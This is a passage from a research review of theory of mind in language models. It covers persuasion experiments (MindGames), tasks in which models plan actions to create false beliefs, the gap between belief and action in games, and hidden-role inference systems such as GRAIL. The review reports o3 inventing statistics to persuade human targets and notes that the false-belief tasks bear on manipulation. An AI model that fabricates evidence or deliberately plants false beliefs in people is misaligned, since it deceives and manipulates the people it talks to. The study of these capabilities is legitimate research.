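The first factor is the probability of avoiding the two facts that make the unwanted proposal (B in the example) attractive. The part in brackets is the probability that both necessary facts come up among the other seven. The chance is highest, at 7.5%, when n = 6.

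### Experiment 1: a rational bot

The target in Experiment 1 was a bot that gave scripted replies. Before each reply, GPT-4o checked whether the persuader's message asked about the bot's knowledge or values and whether it disclosed any of the nine facts. The bot answered questions truthfully and treated whatever the persuader told it about the proposals as true, but it gave no information unless asked and ignored every other kind of argument.

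Moore and colleagues compared o3 with the 124 people from their 2025 study, using about 200 games for each type of persuader in each condition.

| Condition | Measure | Humans | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Success | 29% | 6% |
| Hidden | Questions per game | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Hidden | Disclosures per game | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Revealed | Success | 22% | 65% |
| Revealed | Questions per game | 3.4 | 3.3 |
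| Revealed | Disclosures per game | 2.4 | 4.0 |

When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it was much better than people at working out which facts would change the bot's choice. But it did about as well as someone revealing facts at random when it had to find out for itself what the bot knew and valued.

In one hidden game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these effects until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both. o3 next claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects. Nothing in the game supports this claim, and the bot ignored it. A human player who won on a different topic began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it liked, then compared two proposals on two attributes.

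OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview had shown the same tendency in 2025. It disclosed 2.3 facts on average in its first message in the hidden condition, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight. In about an eighth of hidden games, o1-preview revealed so much that the bot settled permanently on the proposal best for itself.

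The human results are also an imperfect standard for planning theory of mind. Some people never persuaded the bot, while others always did. People also did no better in the revealed condition, where they could see the bot's knowledge and values, although this should have made the task easier. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand the instructions. They also had to rerun the revealed condition because of an error, so the two groups took part at different times.

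### Experiments 2 and 3: human targets

In Experiment 2, people took the bot's place as the target. Moore and colleagues assigned them values, showed them the same kind of partial information, and offered them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. Of the 413 trials, Moore and colleagues excluded 47 that were unfinished and another 182 in which the target's choice before the conversation did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184.

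In Experiment 3, the targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now also try to change those values. The same exclusions reduced 422 trials to 146.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games |
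| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games |

In the hidden condition, o3's lead over people could be due to chance in both experiments. Its lead in the revealed condition is more reliable, though the 94% comes from only 18 games. The screening in Experiment 3 removed about three-quarters of o3's finished games but only about half of the human persuaders'. Targets made their initial choices before reading any messages, so o3 cannot have caused this difference, but o3's results come from a small and unusual group of targets.

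The model o3 persuaded people while asking fewer questions than human persuaders did. In the hidden condition, it asked 0.4 questions per game in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiment 3, and disclosed 4.4 and 5.1 facts. Human persuaders asked 1.6 and 1.3 questions.

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation a person had with another person or with o3. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, the facts that o3 disclosed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, yet o3 persuaded 51% of the people. This gap is their main reason for concluding that o3 persuades by means other than planning theory of mind. They suggest that o3 has an "associative" theory of mind, which links situations to arguments that tend to work, whereas people can also use a causal model of what the other person believes and wants.

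By the same calculation, however, the human persuaders' facts would also have won over the bot in 2% of the hidden games and in none of the revealed ones. Experiment 1 had shown that people could tailor facts to a target, but they evidently did not need to with other people. The results reflect how persuasion usually works as much as they reflect a weakness in o3.

### What persuaded the people?

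Part of the gap between people and the bot comes from how they handle ties. When two options are equally good, the bot always keeps its earlier choice, while a person may switch as a courtesy to the persuader. In Experiment 2, people made the choice the bot would have made in 61% of games and a different but equally good one in 20%. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better than the bot's, judged by the person's assigned values and all nine facts.

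The people were therefore not persuaded to make worse choices than the bot's. Many games contained a proposal that was better for both players than the target's initial choice. In the worked example, a target that moves from C to A gains even if it was persuaded by a bad argument.

The published conversations also show o3 inventing evidence. The game specifies only whether a proposal increases or decreases something. But o3 told one person that a larger school menu would cause 15–20% more food waste, and another that turbines would raise local biodiversity by over 20%. The bot would have ignored such claims, but a person has no easy way to check them.

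Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding conversations with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. When they took the number of disclosed facts and message length into account, disclosing more facts was not clearly associated with more success in either experiment, and longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2. By contrast, Stafford reports in *Language models are persuasive* that the amount of information in a model's dialogues predicted how persuasive they were, whatever strategy the researchers had asked it to use. MindGames has only nine facts, which may be too few for such an effect to appear.

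### Could o3 have failed for other reasons?

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the bot for reasons other than a lack of planning theory of mind, such as trouble planning over several steps or remembering what it has learned. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information: the nine facts, the five the target knows and the target's three values. Moore and colleagues gave o3 only the messages of the current conversation, so any plan from its private reasoning on an earlier turn was probably lost. The revealed condition does not rule this out, because a persuader can win there with one message.

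The 2025 study offers a better test. Moore and colleagues tried several variants of the hidden condition with o1-preview, using 20 games for each.

- With the ordinary instructions, o1-preview succeeded about 20% of the time.
- A hint that it could ask about the target's knowledge and values led to more questions but no more success.
- After reading an example of a perfectly played game, it succeeded 60% of the time.
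- When it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn, it succeeded 80% of the time.

The last result is about as good as o1-preview's 78% in the revealed condition. The model could evidently find out what the target knew and valued, remember the answers and choose the right facts when the format made asking a clear option. DeepSeek-R1 also did better in this format. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, asked more questions but still failed, so asking too few questions was not their only problem.

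Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. This is reasonable, since someone who understands that others have different knowledge and values should want to find out what these are. But a model could have learned to start arguing as soon as it is told to persuade. It would then fail in the ordinary format even if it could reason well about the target.

A second concern is that the bot volunteers nothing, unlike people in normal conversation. A person might ask which option is best for the environment, revealing a value without being asked. Models learn mostly from cooperative conversations and may rely on such cues. Their absence may explain part of o3's failure against the bot, but the cues cannot explain most of o3's success with people. If o3 had used them to choose the right facts, those facts would usually have persuaded the bot too.

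Finally, GPT-4o sometimes misclassified messages. In a sample of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater judged to contain a disclosure and 3 of the 17 that contained a question. It had one false positive for questions and none for disclosures. o3 could have lost some games because of these misses, especially if its dense style was harder to classify. The audit does not report results separately for o3 and people. But o3 won 65% of the revealed games with the same classifier, so these errors are unlikely to account for its 6% win rate in the hidden condition.

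The result for the explicit format is harder to interpret. The model used a structured message to name the facts it wanted to disclose, and the bot used that message directly, without GPT-4o. The format also prevented the model from revealing facts by accident while making an argument. Some of the improvement from 20% to 80% may therefore have nothing to do with asking. Moore and colleagues did not report this variant for o3.

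### Changing beliefs through actions

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether models could plan what others would believe without talking to them. In their task, which reverses the false-belief test, the model has to arrange events so that a character ends up with a particular belief.

The model receives a list of goals and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge. The characters go wherever the model sends them. They see everything that happens in their room, learn nothing about other rooms and make no assumptions. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send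 her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to the reception.

Some goals involve second-order beliefs. Suppose the model's goal is to make Olivia wrongly believe that Liam thinks the laptop is in the desk. The model can put the laptop in the desk while both are watching, send Olivia away and then move the laptop to a cabinet in front of Liam. Liam now knows where it is, but Olivia has no reason to think his belief has changed. A goal can require a true or false belief at either level. Slater and colleagues combined up to three such goals in a task.

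The test had 600 tasks, 160 with only true beliefs and 440 with at least one false belief. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so one person attempted each task. The false-belief rates below come from the published results, and the true-belief rates follow from the variances that Slater and colleagues report.

| Participant | True-belief tasks | False-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |
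| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Humans | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |

GPT-5's lead over people comes entirely from the tasks that require creating a false belief. Letting the character watch is often enough to create a true belief, but creating a false one requires controlling what the character sees and when. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, matched GPT-5 on true beliefs but almost never created a false one, so success with true beliefs is weak evidence of planning theory of mind.

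In a summary of the study, Slater and colleagues call the greater difficulty of creating false beliefs "a modest piece of reassurance", because manipulation often depends on false beliefs. The table gives little reason for reassurance about stronger models, since the gap was 35 points for people but only 8 for GPT-5. The study also measured only whether models could create false beliefs when asked, not whether they would choose to.

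The comparison with people has limits. The participants had passed two practice tasks but were not experts, and they used a click-and-drag display, which Slater and colleagues introduced after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot study. Human performance varied less than GPT-5's when the same goals appeared in different settings, such as a hotel or a hospital, so GPT-5 may have relied partly on associations with particular settings.

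Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story where the goals were achieved and answered questions about what everyone believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% of the false-belief tasks in this form but only 48% when it had to act. GPT-5 scored about the same in both forms, 77% and 80%. It got a question wrong in 102 tasks but completed 74 of those by acting. A wrong answer about a situation is therefore poor evidence that the model could not bring it about.

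### Known and unknown minds

GPT-5's success and o3's failure are compatible because the two tasks require different things. In the action study, the model knows the rules by which characters form beliefs, and it decides what each of them sees. It never has to discover what someone already thinks or wants. This resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o3 also outperformed people. In both cases the model starts with a known state of mind and works out how to change it, and keeping careful track of the information may be enough.

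In the hidden condition, the model must also find out what the other party thinks, and o3 failed in this condition. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning models from 2025 could plan how to change someone's mind when they had enough information about what that person thought, but did not reliably seek that information when it was missing. This is a narrower weakness than a general lack of planning theory of mind. The conclusion is tentative because no model was tested in both studies.

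An impostor in a hidden-role game needs some of the skills GPT-5 showed, for example when it lets a crewmate see it standing at a task. But real players, unlike the characters in the action study, may suspect that someone is staging what they see. A crewmate looking for the impostor has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what the other players are thinking and can't ask them in a silent game.

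Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model in the published MindGames results is o3, from April 2025, and the newest in the action study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. In MindGames, o3 did no better than o1-preview in the hidden condition. In the action study, success with false beliefs rose from 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, to 80% for GPT-5, released less than a year later. Because results can change that fast, o3's 6% is weak evidence of how current models would do. Running the ordinary and explicit formats of MindGames on a current model would show whether it now asks questions unprompted and can use the answers.

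## Do models act on what they know about other minds?

A model can correctly predict what another player will do and then fail to use that prediction when choosing its own move. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to them. A person who knows that an opponent always plays rock will play paper, so a test of how well people predict others usually also indicates how well they will respond. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this of language models, which often reason inconsistently across different questions about the same situation.

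A player in a hidden-role game has to form a belief about the other players' roles and then use it to choose an action. If researchers ask about the belief, the player also has to state it. A failure at any of these steps can look like poor theory of mind.

### Losing to an opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured how much each model gave away:

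regret per round = average of (best possible reward − reward received)

A perfect player has a regret of 0, and a random player has a regret of about 1. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
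|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Some of the models chose all three moves about equally often. That is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it gives up almost every advantage against this one.

The high prediction rates are weaker evidence of a belief about the opponent than they seem. Riemer and colleagues obtained them by checking which move the model assigned the highest probability as the next word in a record where the same move appeared repeatedly. When Mixtral was asked for the next move instead, it was right 60% of the time, and when it reasoned in writing first, it was right 34% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The high rates may therefore reflect the model continuing a pattern in the text without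 any belief about the opponent.

A different version of the experiment avoids this problem. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, and its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the opponent's habits from scratch. The model did not need to form or state a belief about the opponent, so the loss must have come from how it used the information it was given.

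A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It predicted only 64% of moves correctly, but its regret was just 0.07. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.54. Against opponents that reacted to earlier moves, however, its regret rose to 0.91.

### Household tasks with few messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests functional theory of mind with 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, nearly all for two or three agents. Every task bars agents from some rooms and limits how many messages they can send. In 57% of tasks, agents can message only certain others. Each agent knows some private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, but has to work out for itself who needs them. The researchers accepted a task only if agents could complete it when they all knew everything.

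A run succeeds if everything in the house ends up as the goal requires. Afterwards, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows, such as what state it thinks the fridge is in. Seven models attempted each task three times.

| Model | Standard tasks: solved | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: solved | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
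| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

No model solved any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. The results for hard tasks fit this conclusion, but on standard tasks the two averages are almost equal, and four of the seven models did better at acting than at answering.

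The way the researchers built the hard set also widens the gap. An AI agent wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed to complete (80% for the standard set). Solving a task also requires many correct choices by several agents, while a belief question requires only one answer. The pass rates are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests that each model made three attempts at only 40 of the 150 tasks in each set. For the last three models in the table, some attempts were missing and counted as failures.

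In an audit of 40 failures, Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent did not share a crucial fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know was aware of it. In one task, the only agent that knew the right table first wrote to someone it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach. These agents may have failed to use a belief about their partners, or they may not have considered what their partners knew until a question prompted them to.

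### Hints that players must read for their reasons

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks in ascending order, using a limited supply of hints about the colour or number of a card. A hint's literal content is seldom enough, so the receiver must work out why a teammate chose it. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play 30 to 50 five-player games each. With every hint, the giver wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver wrote down its interpretation. Another language model then scored how well these statements matched.

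Game scores correlated at 0.76 with how accurately receivers judged the givers' reasons, a first-order skill, and at 0.58 with how accurately givers judged the receivers' interpretations, a second-order skill. Liang and colleagues conclude that first-order skill matters more, but with 14 models the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

Some models made equally good statements but played very differently. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 75.8 and 76.0 out of 100 for theory of mind but scored 7.2 and 25.6 out of 100 in the game. The five reasoning models averaged 25 in the game and the nine others 12, although the two groups' theory-of-mind averages were much closer, at 72 and 67. Even the best player, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 30. The theory-of-mind scores depend on a language model's ratings, and it may score vague statements too highly.

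*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) describes a word game with an eavesdropper. Two players, Alice and Bob, share four numbered secret words, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each round, Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one hint per digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and the eavesdropper, Eve, both guess the code. Eve doesn't know the secret words, but she sees all past hints and codes. Alice and Bob win if they last eight rounds without two misunderstandings or two interceptions, so Alice's hints have to be clear to Bob and obscure to Eve.

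Lupu and colleagues compared six agents over 32 games with each of three random seeds, and collected ten games by human teams playing against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. The language models played worse than both the people and a simple program that picks hints from the 16 words closest in meaning to each secret word. The program does not model what Eve might be thinking. It does well because Alice and Bob measure similarity between words in the same way. When the two used different measures and chose from more than 128 words, most games ended in misunderstandings. Alice and Bob can therefore score well in Decrypto by sharing a measure of similarity, without reasoning about what Eve is thinking.

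To test theory of mind more directly, Lupu and colleagues asked Alice, after she had given her hints, to predict Eve's guess. If Alice expects Eve to guess the code correctly, she should have chosen different hints, so her prediction can show that she failed to act on what she believed. In another test, they told Eve the secret words and asked what a second eavesdropper, who had not heard them, would guess. If Eve names the secret words, she has wrongly attributed her own knowledge to the second eavesdropper. Recent reasoning models did significantly worse on these tests than older models.

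### Comparing beliefs inside the model with its answers and actions

A model may hold a belief that it doesn't state accurately. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested for this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* using probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact about a game from a language model's internal activity. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-choice games, a variant of poker, and the hidden-role game The Chameleon. One player there doesn't know the secret word that the others share and has to blend in while everyone gives one-word clues.

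In four of five comparisons, including who the chameleon was, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was the secret word, which required a different kind of probe. Sobotka and colleagues therefore conclude that one point at which models lose information is when they state what they believe. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on examples with the correct answers, while the models answered without such training.

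They also found problems in how the models formed beliefs. When identifying an opponent's type took one inference, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When it took two successive inferences, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it was sometimes close to chance. The models' internal beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely as games went on. By the third turn of poker and The Chameleon, the correlation between their belief updates and the correct ones was less than half its initial value.

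The last loss came when the models used their beliefs about the opponent to choose a move. Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to suggest a different belief. In the repeated games, play shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50%. This could mean that beliefs have little effect on play, or that the probes found a different representation of the belief from the one the model relies on.

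The order of the options also affected the models' choices. If the best reply to a model's own belief came first in the list, the model often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but if it came second, the probability was much lower. In a vote, the same bias would favour whichever player the prompt lists first. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently improve the models' results.

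Models can also fail to act on knowledge that has nothing to do with minds. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss 20B to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a map it could see in full. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

Joshi found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's captures did not track its stated suspicions in chess with a secretly movable royal piece. On turns when the model named at least two suspects and captured a piece, the captured piece was one of those suspects 26% of the time, compared with about 29% if beliefs and captures were paired at random. The model won one game by capturing a piece to which it had assigned no probability.

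The belief that the model seemed to ignore was not worth using, because its probabilities were less accurate than an even spread over all the opponent's pieces. No other predictor that Joshi tested reliably beat an even spread either. Players also capture pieces for ordinary tactical reasons. The model's clearest error was therefore to state so much confidence on so little evidence. A possible reason, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), is that a model's stated confidence reflects which answer it is prepared to commit to more than whether the answer is right.

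Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (*Belief Without Behavior*, 2026) studied 11 models that process both images and text. One agent knows which of two boxes contains money and has to guide another agent to the money or mislead that agent, using movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. The prompt supplies the first agent's beliefs and preferences, so if it doesn't signal, it has failed to use information it was given. Most of the models did not move or look consistently towards either box. Qwen3-VL 4B kept moving towards the money even when its instructions called for deception. InternVL 14B gave clear signals when it was supposed to help, but the agents watching it did not reliably follow them. Those agents may have misread the signals, or read them correctly and failed to act on them. No people took the test, and none of the models had more than 15 billion parameters.

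*Readable Minds* (2026) found that poker agents can act on what they know about their opponents. Agents with a memory of earlier hands wrote descriptions of how their opponents played and used these descriptions to deceive them. Agents without memory never did so.

### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, comes closest to showing where the loss occurs. He tested 28 models on a game in which the player and a teammate compete against two opponents. In one scenario, the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. Someone then replaces the apple with a ball. The teammate will have to name what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns a point. The player can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone about it, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, so the player should tell the teammate about the ball in this scenario,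 but pass in one where the teammate already knows.

Other scenarios test whether players recognise their own ignorance. If a player leaves the room while others stay, the contents may have changed, so the player should ask. A crewmate who returns to a room in Among Us has a similar problem.

When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. The ten human participants did well on every task, though Ackerman recruited them through groups interested in AI alignment and does not consider them typical.

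He then gave some of the more capable models two easier versions, again without reasoning. In one, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. In the other, the model read the story and answered a question about someone's knowledge or belief instead of acting.

| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows | 89% | 98% | 95% |
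| Whether the teammate's belief is true | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Whether the player itself knows | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether someone is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% | not tested |

In the second row, the models could work out the teammate's belief when asked, and could act correctly when someone else had worked it out, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. The comparison is approximate, because the question was about what a mistaken teammate believed, while many errors in the game came from telling a teammate something they already believed. In the third row, the models had trouble forming the belief, since they also answered badly when asked what they themselves knew. In the last row, part of the problem was using the list, because the models still made many mistakes even when they had it.

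With step-by-step reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks. Reasoning helped most when the right choice was to say nothing. The models often restated the facts of the story and sometimes worked through who knew what, producing something like Ackerman's list. They also got better at lying to opponents when lying was useful.

Okcu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning improved the use of beliefs. They estimated the value the model lost by not choosing the best action given its decoded beliefs and apparent preferences. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterward, even though probes identified the model's location less accurately after reasoning (13%, down from 35%). Reasoning may therefore help a model act on its beliefs without making them more precise, although the location may just be harder to decode when the model is about to name a move.

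These results, the Hanabi scores and the distilled DeepSeek model's strong play suggest that reasoning often improves models' actions more than their stated beliefs. Decrypto shows that reasoning doesn't improve every skill. The crewmates in SocialGrid voted with little or no reasoning, and Ackerman found the largest failures under that condition.

### Votes as evidence of belief

These results make it risky to infer a player's beliefs from its votes. Suppose that a voter has identified an impostor in a share b of votes and acts on this knowledge in a share u of those cases. Otherwise it guesses, with a chance c of being right. Its expected accuracy is

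b × u + (1 − b × u) × c

b and u affect the result only through their product. With c at one in three, a voter that identifies an impostor 80% of the time but uses this knowledge in only a quarter of those cases is right 47% of the time. A voter that identifies an impostor 20% of the time and always acts on it has the same accuracy. For both, 57% of the correct votes are lucky guesses. The first voter had correctly identified an impostor in 75% of the cases where it voted wrongly, while the second had done so in none.

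The gap also makes votes less useful to other players. Suppose that impostors always vote for innocent players. If a loyal player identifies an impostor 80% of the time and always acts on it, only 13% of its votes go to innocent players, so an impostor is 7.5 times as likely as a loyal player to cast such a vote. If the loyal player acts on its knowledge only a quarter of the time, 53% of its votes go to innocent players, and an impostor is only 1.9 times as likely to cast one. An observer who assumes that everyone votes as they believe will suspect too many loyal players.

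Asking models for their beliefs alongside their votes, as SocialGrid does with its trust scores, helps show whether they act on those beliefs, but a poor score could mean that the model had no useful belief or that it stated one badly. The gap between belief and action may also be smaller for votes than for household tasks, because naming a suspect is almost the same as stating a belief. In most of the Mafia games with belief questions, the large majority of votes matched the voter's stated suspicion. Proposing a team or deciding whom to follow takes more planning, so a model could more easily fail to use a correct belief.

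To test separately whether models act on their beliefs, researchers could tell some voters who the impostors are, much as Riemer and colleagues revealed the opponent's next move. If those voters still choose innocent players, they are failing to use the information. If they vote correctly, the original errors probably occurred because the model failed to work out the roles or to apply its conclusions to the vote without a reminder.

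## What makes agents better at inferring hidden roles?

Researchers have tried two ways to make language-model agents better at inferring hidden roles. One leaves the inference to a separate program and uses the language model mainly to read and write messages. The other trains the language model itself on games in which the trainer knows the true roles. Both have produced large gains, but nearly all the tests include conversation, so they only partly show whether the agents became better at inferring roles from actions.

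### A factor graph for Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, an agent that plays the loyal side in a six-player version of Avalon with two spies and no Merlin. It uses a factor graph to infer who the spies are, a language model to handle the conversation, and fixed rules to choose its actions. As leader, GRAIL proposes the players it rates most likely to be loyal. After the first round, it approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely loyal than not.

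A factor graph consists of variables and factors, and each factor scores how well the values of certain variables fit together. GRAIL's graph has a variable for each player's role (spy or loyal) and three variables for each mission: its team, the votes on that team and the result. It leaves out rejected teams, which DeepRole used as evidence.

One factor is a hard constraint that rules out any assignment without exactly two spies. The other factors, one per player, serve as the behaviour model. In each, a small neural network takes the record of missions so far and returns the probability that the player is a spy. Rahimirad and colleagues trained the network on more than 100,000 human games without chat, nearly all from the website where DeepRole had played. Accuracy levelled off at between 2,500 and 5,000 games, so a few thousand would have been enough.

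An algorithm called max-product belief propagation then combines the factors. With exactly two spies, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose GRAIL is playing with Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve. Alice and Bob's mission fails, and so does the next one, with Carol, Dave and Eve. Each group must contain one spy, so the correct probabilities are 1/2 each for Alice and Bob and 1/3 each for the other three. If the network returns these values, the odds are 1 each for Alice and Bob and 0.5 each for the others. The score for each pair of suspects is the product of their odds.

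| Pair of spies | Weight in the graph | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 1 × 1 = 1 | No, because the second mission also failed |
| Alice or Bob with Carol, Dave or Eve | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Two of Carol, Dave and Eve | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | No, because the first mission also failed |

GRAIL calculates its belief that a player is a spy by comparing the highest-scoring pair that includes the player with the highest-scoring pair that does not. For Alice this is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and for Carol it is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33. The graph therefore gives its highest score to a pair that the rules exclude, because GRAIL has no factor for the rule that a failed mission includes at least one spy. The network can learn that members of failed teams are suspicious, but it scores each player separately, so the graph cannot represent the constraint that at least one of these three is a spy.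 DeepRole's consistency check would have ruled out the pair. It is unclear how often this flaw matters in real games, where votes also affect the network's estimates.

The language model plays a deliberately small part in forming GRAIL's beliefs. It reads the chat and GRAIL's current beliefs, then outputs whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The program turns this into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, respectively. If β is 0.1 and the model outputs "up" for Carol, the odds that she is a spy rise from 0.5 to 0.75, which means the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.43. Rahimirad and colleagues ask only for a direction because language models often handle numbers badly.

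### GRAIL's results with and without language

Teams of four GRAIL agents, using GPT-4.1 for the conversation, won 75% of their games against four kinds of spy. Teams running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, won 71%. Each played 80 games, so the difference is only three wins. GRAIL's clear advantage is that it generates only about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per game, compared with about 45,000 for reasoning agents. Its lead over OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini, which won about 40%, is too large to be chance.

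An agent that infers roles well also needs capable teammates to win. Teams of four weaker language-model agents won 20% of their games. Replacing one of them with a GRAIL agent raised the win rate to 23%, and replacing three raised it to 65%.

Rahimirad and colleagues tested inference from actions by setting β to zero, so that the language model had no influence on the beliefs. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the messages, this version still won 75% of 40 games. When they instead took beliefs directly from the language model, the win rate fell sharply with smaller models. The combined system did better than either part alone.

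The 8B model was poor at identifying spies from the chat. Rahimirad and colleagues measured this by F1, which combines the share of accused players who are spies with the share of spies accused. The 8B model scored 0.47 and the 405B model 0.73, whereas accusing everyone would score at least 0.50. The researchers also recalculated GRAIL's beliefs with different values of β. With the 8B model, the accuracy of those beliefs fell from 0.89 at β = 0.05 to 0.76 at β = 0.25, while with the 405B model it stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

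Most of GRAIL's skill at inference therefore comes from the added calculation. As with DeepRole, however, the other players could still talk, which may have affected their votes. Inference was also easier because the spies in these games were instructed to fail missions by default, so a mission with a spy was likely to fail.

Human spies were harder to identify than AI spies. In 30 games, two people played the spies, and one person joined three AI agents on the loyal side. None of the 44 participants knew that AI agents were playing. The loyal side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (p = 0.054), a large difference but a small sample. GRAIL's votes also distinguished teams with spies from teams without them better than the human teammates' votes did. But it never became as confident in its beliefs as it had against AI spies, and the language model's advice mattered more.

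On human games it had not seen in training, the neural network reached an F1 of 0.61, while a rule that called every player a spy would score 0.50. The network's score covers all stages of the game, including the first mission, when there is little evidence. Still, it suggests that the missions and votes of human players reveal only a moderate amount about their roles.

### Roles as a constraint problem

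Xu and colleagues' system, CSP4SDG, also infers roles outside the language model, but it needs no training games. It lists every possible role assignment and deletes those that contradict the known facts. For example, if a mission produced two fail cards, it deletes every assignment with fewer than two spies on that team, a rule that GRAIL's graph lacks.

CSP4SDG then scores the surviving assignments using softer evidence:

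score = w^(number of assertions that fit) × (1 + sum of the weights of the hypotheses that fit)

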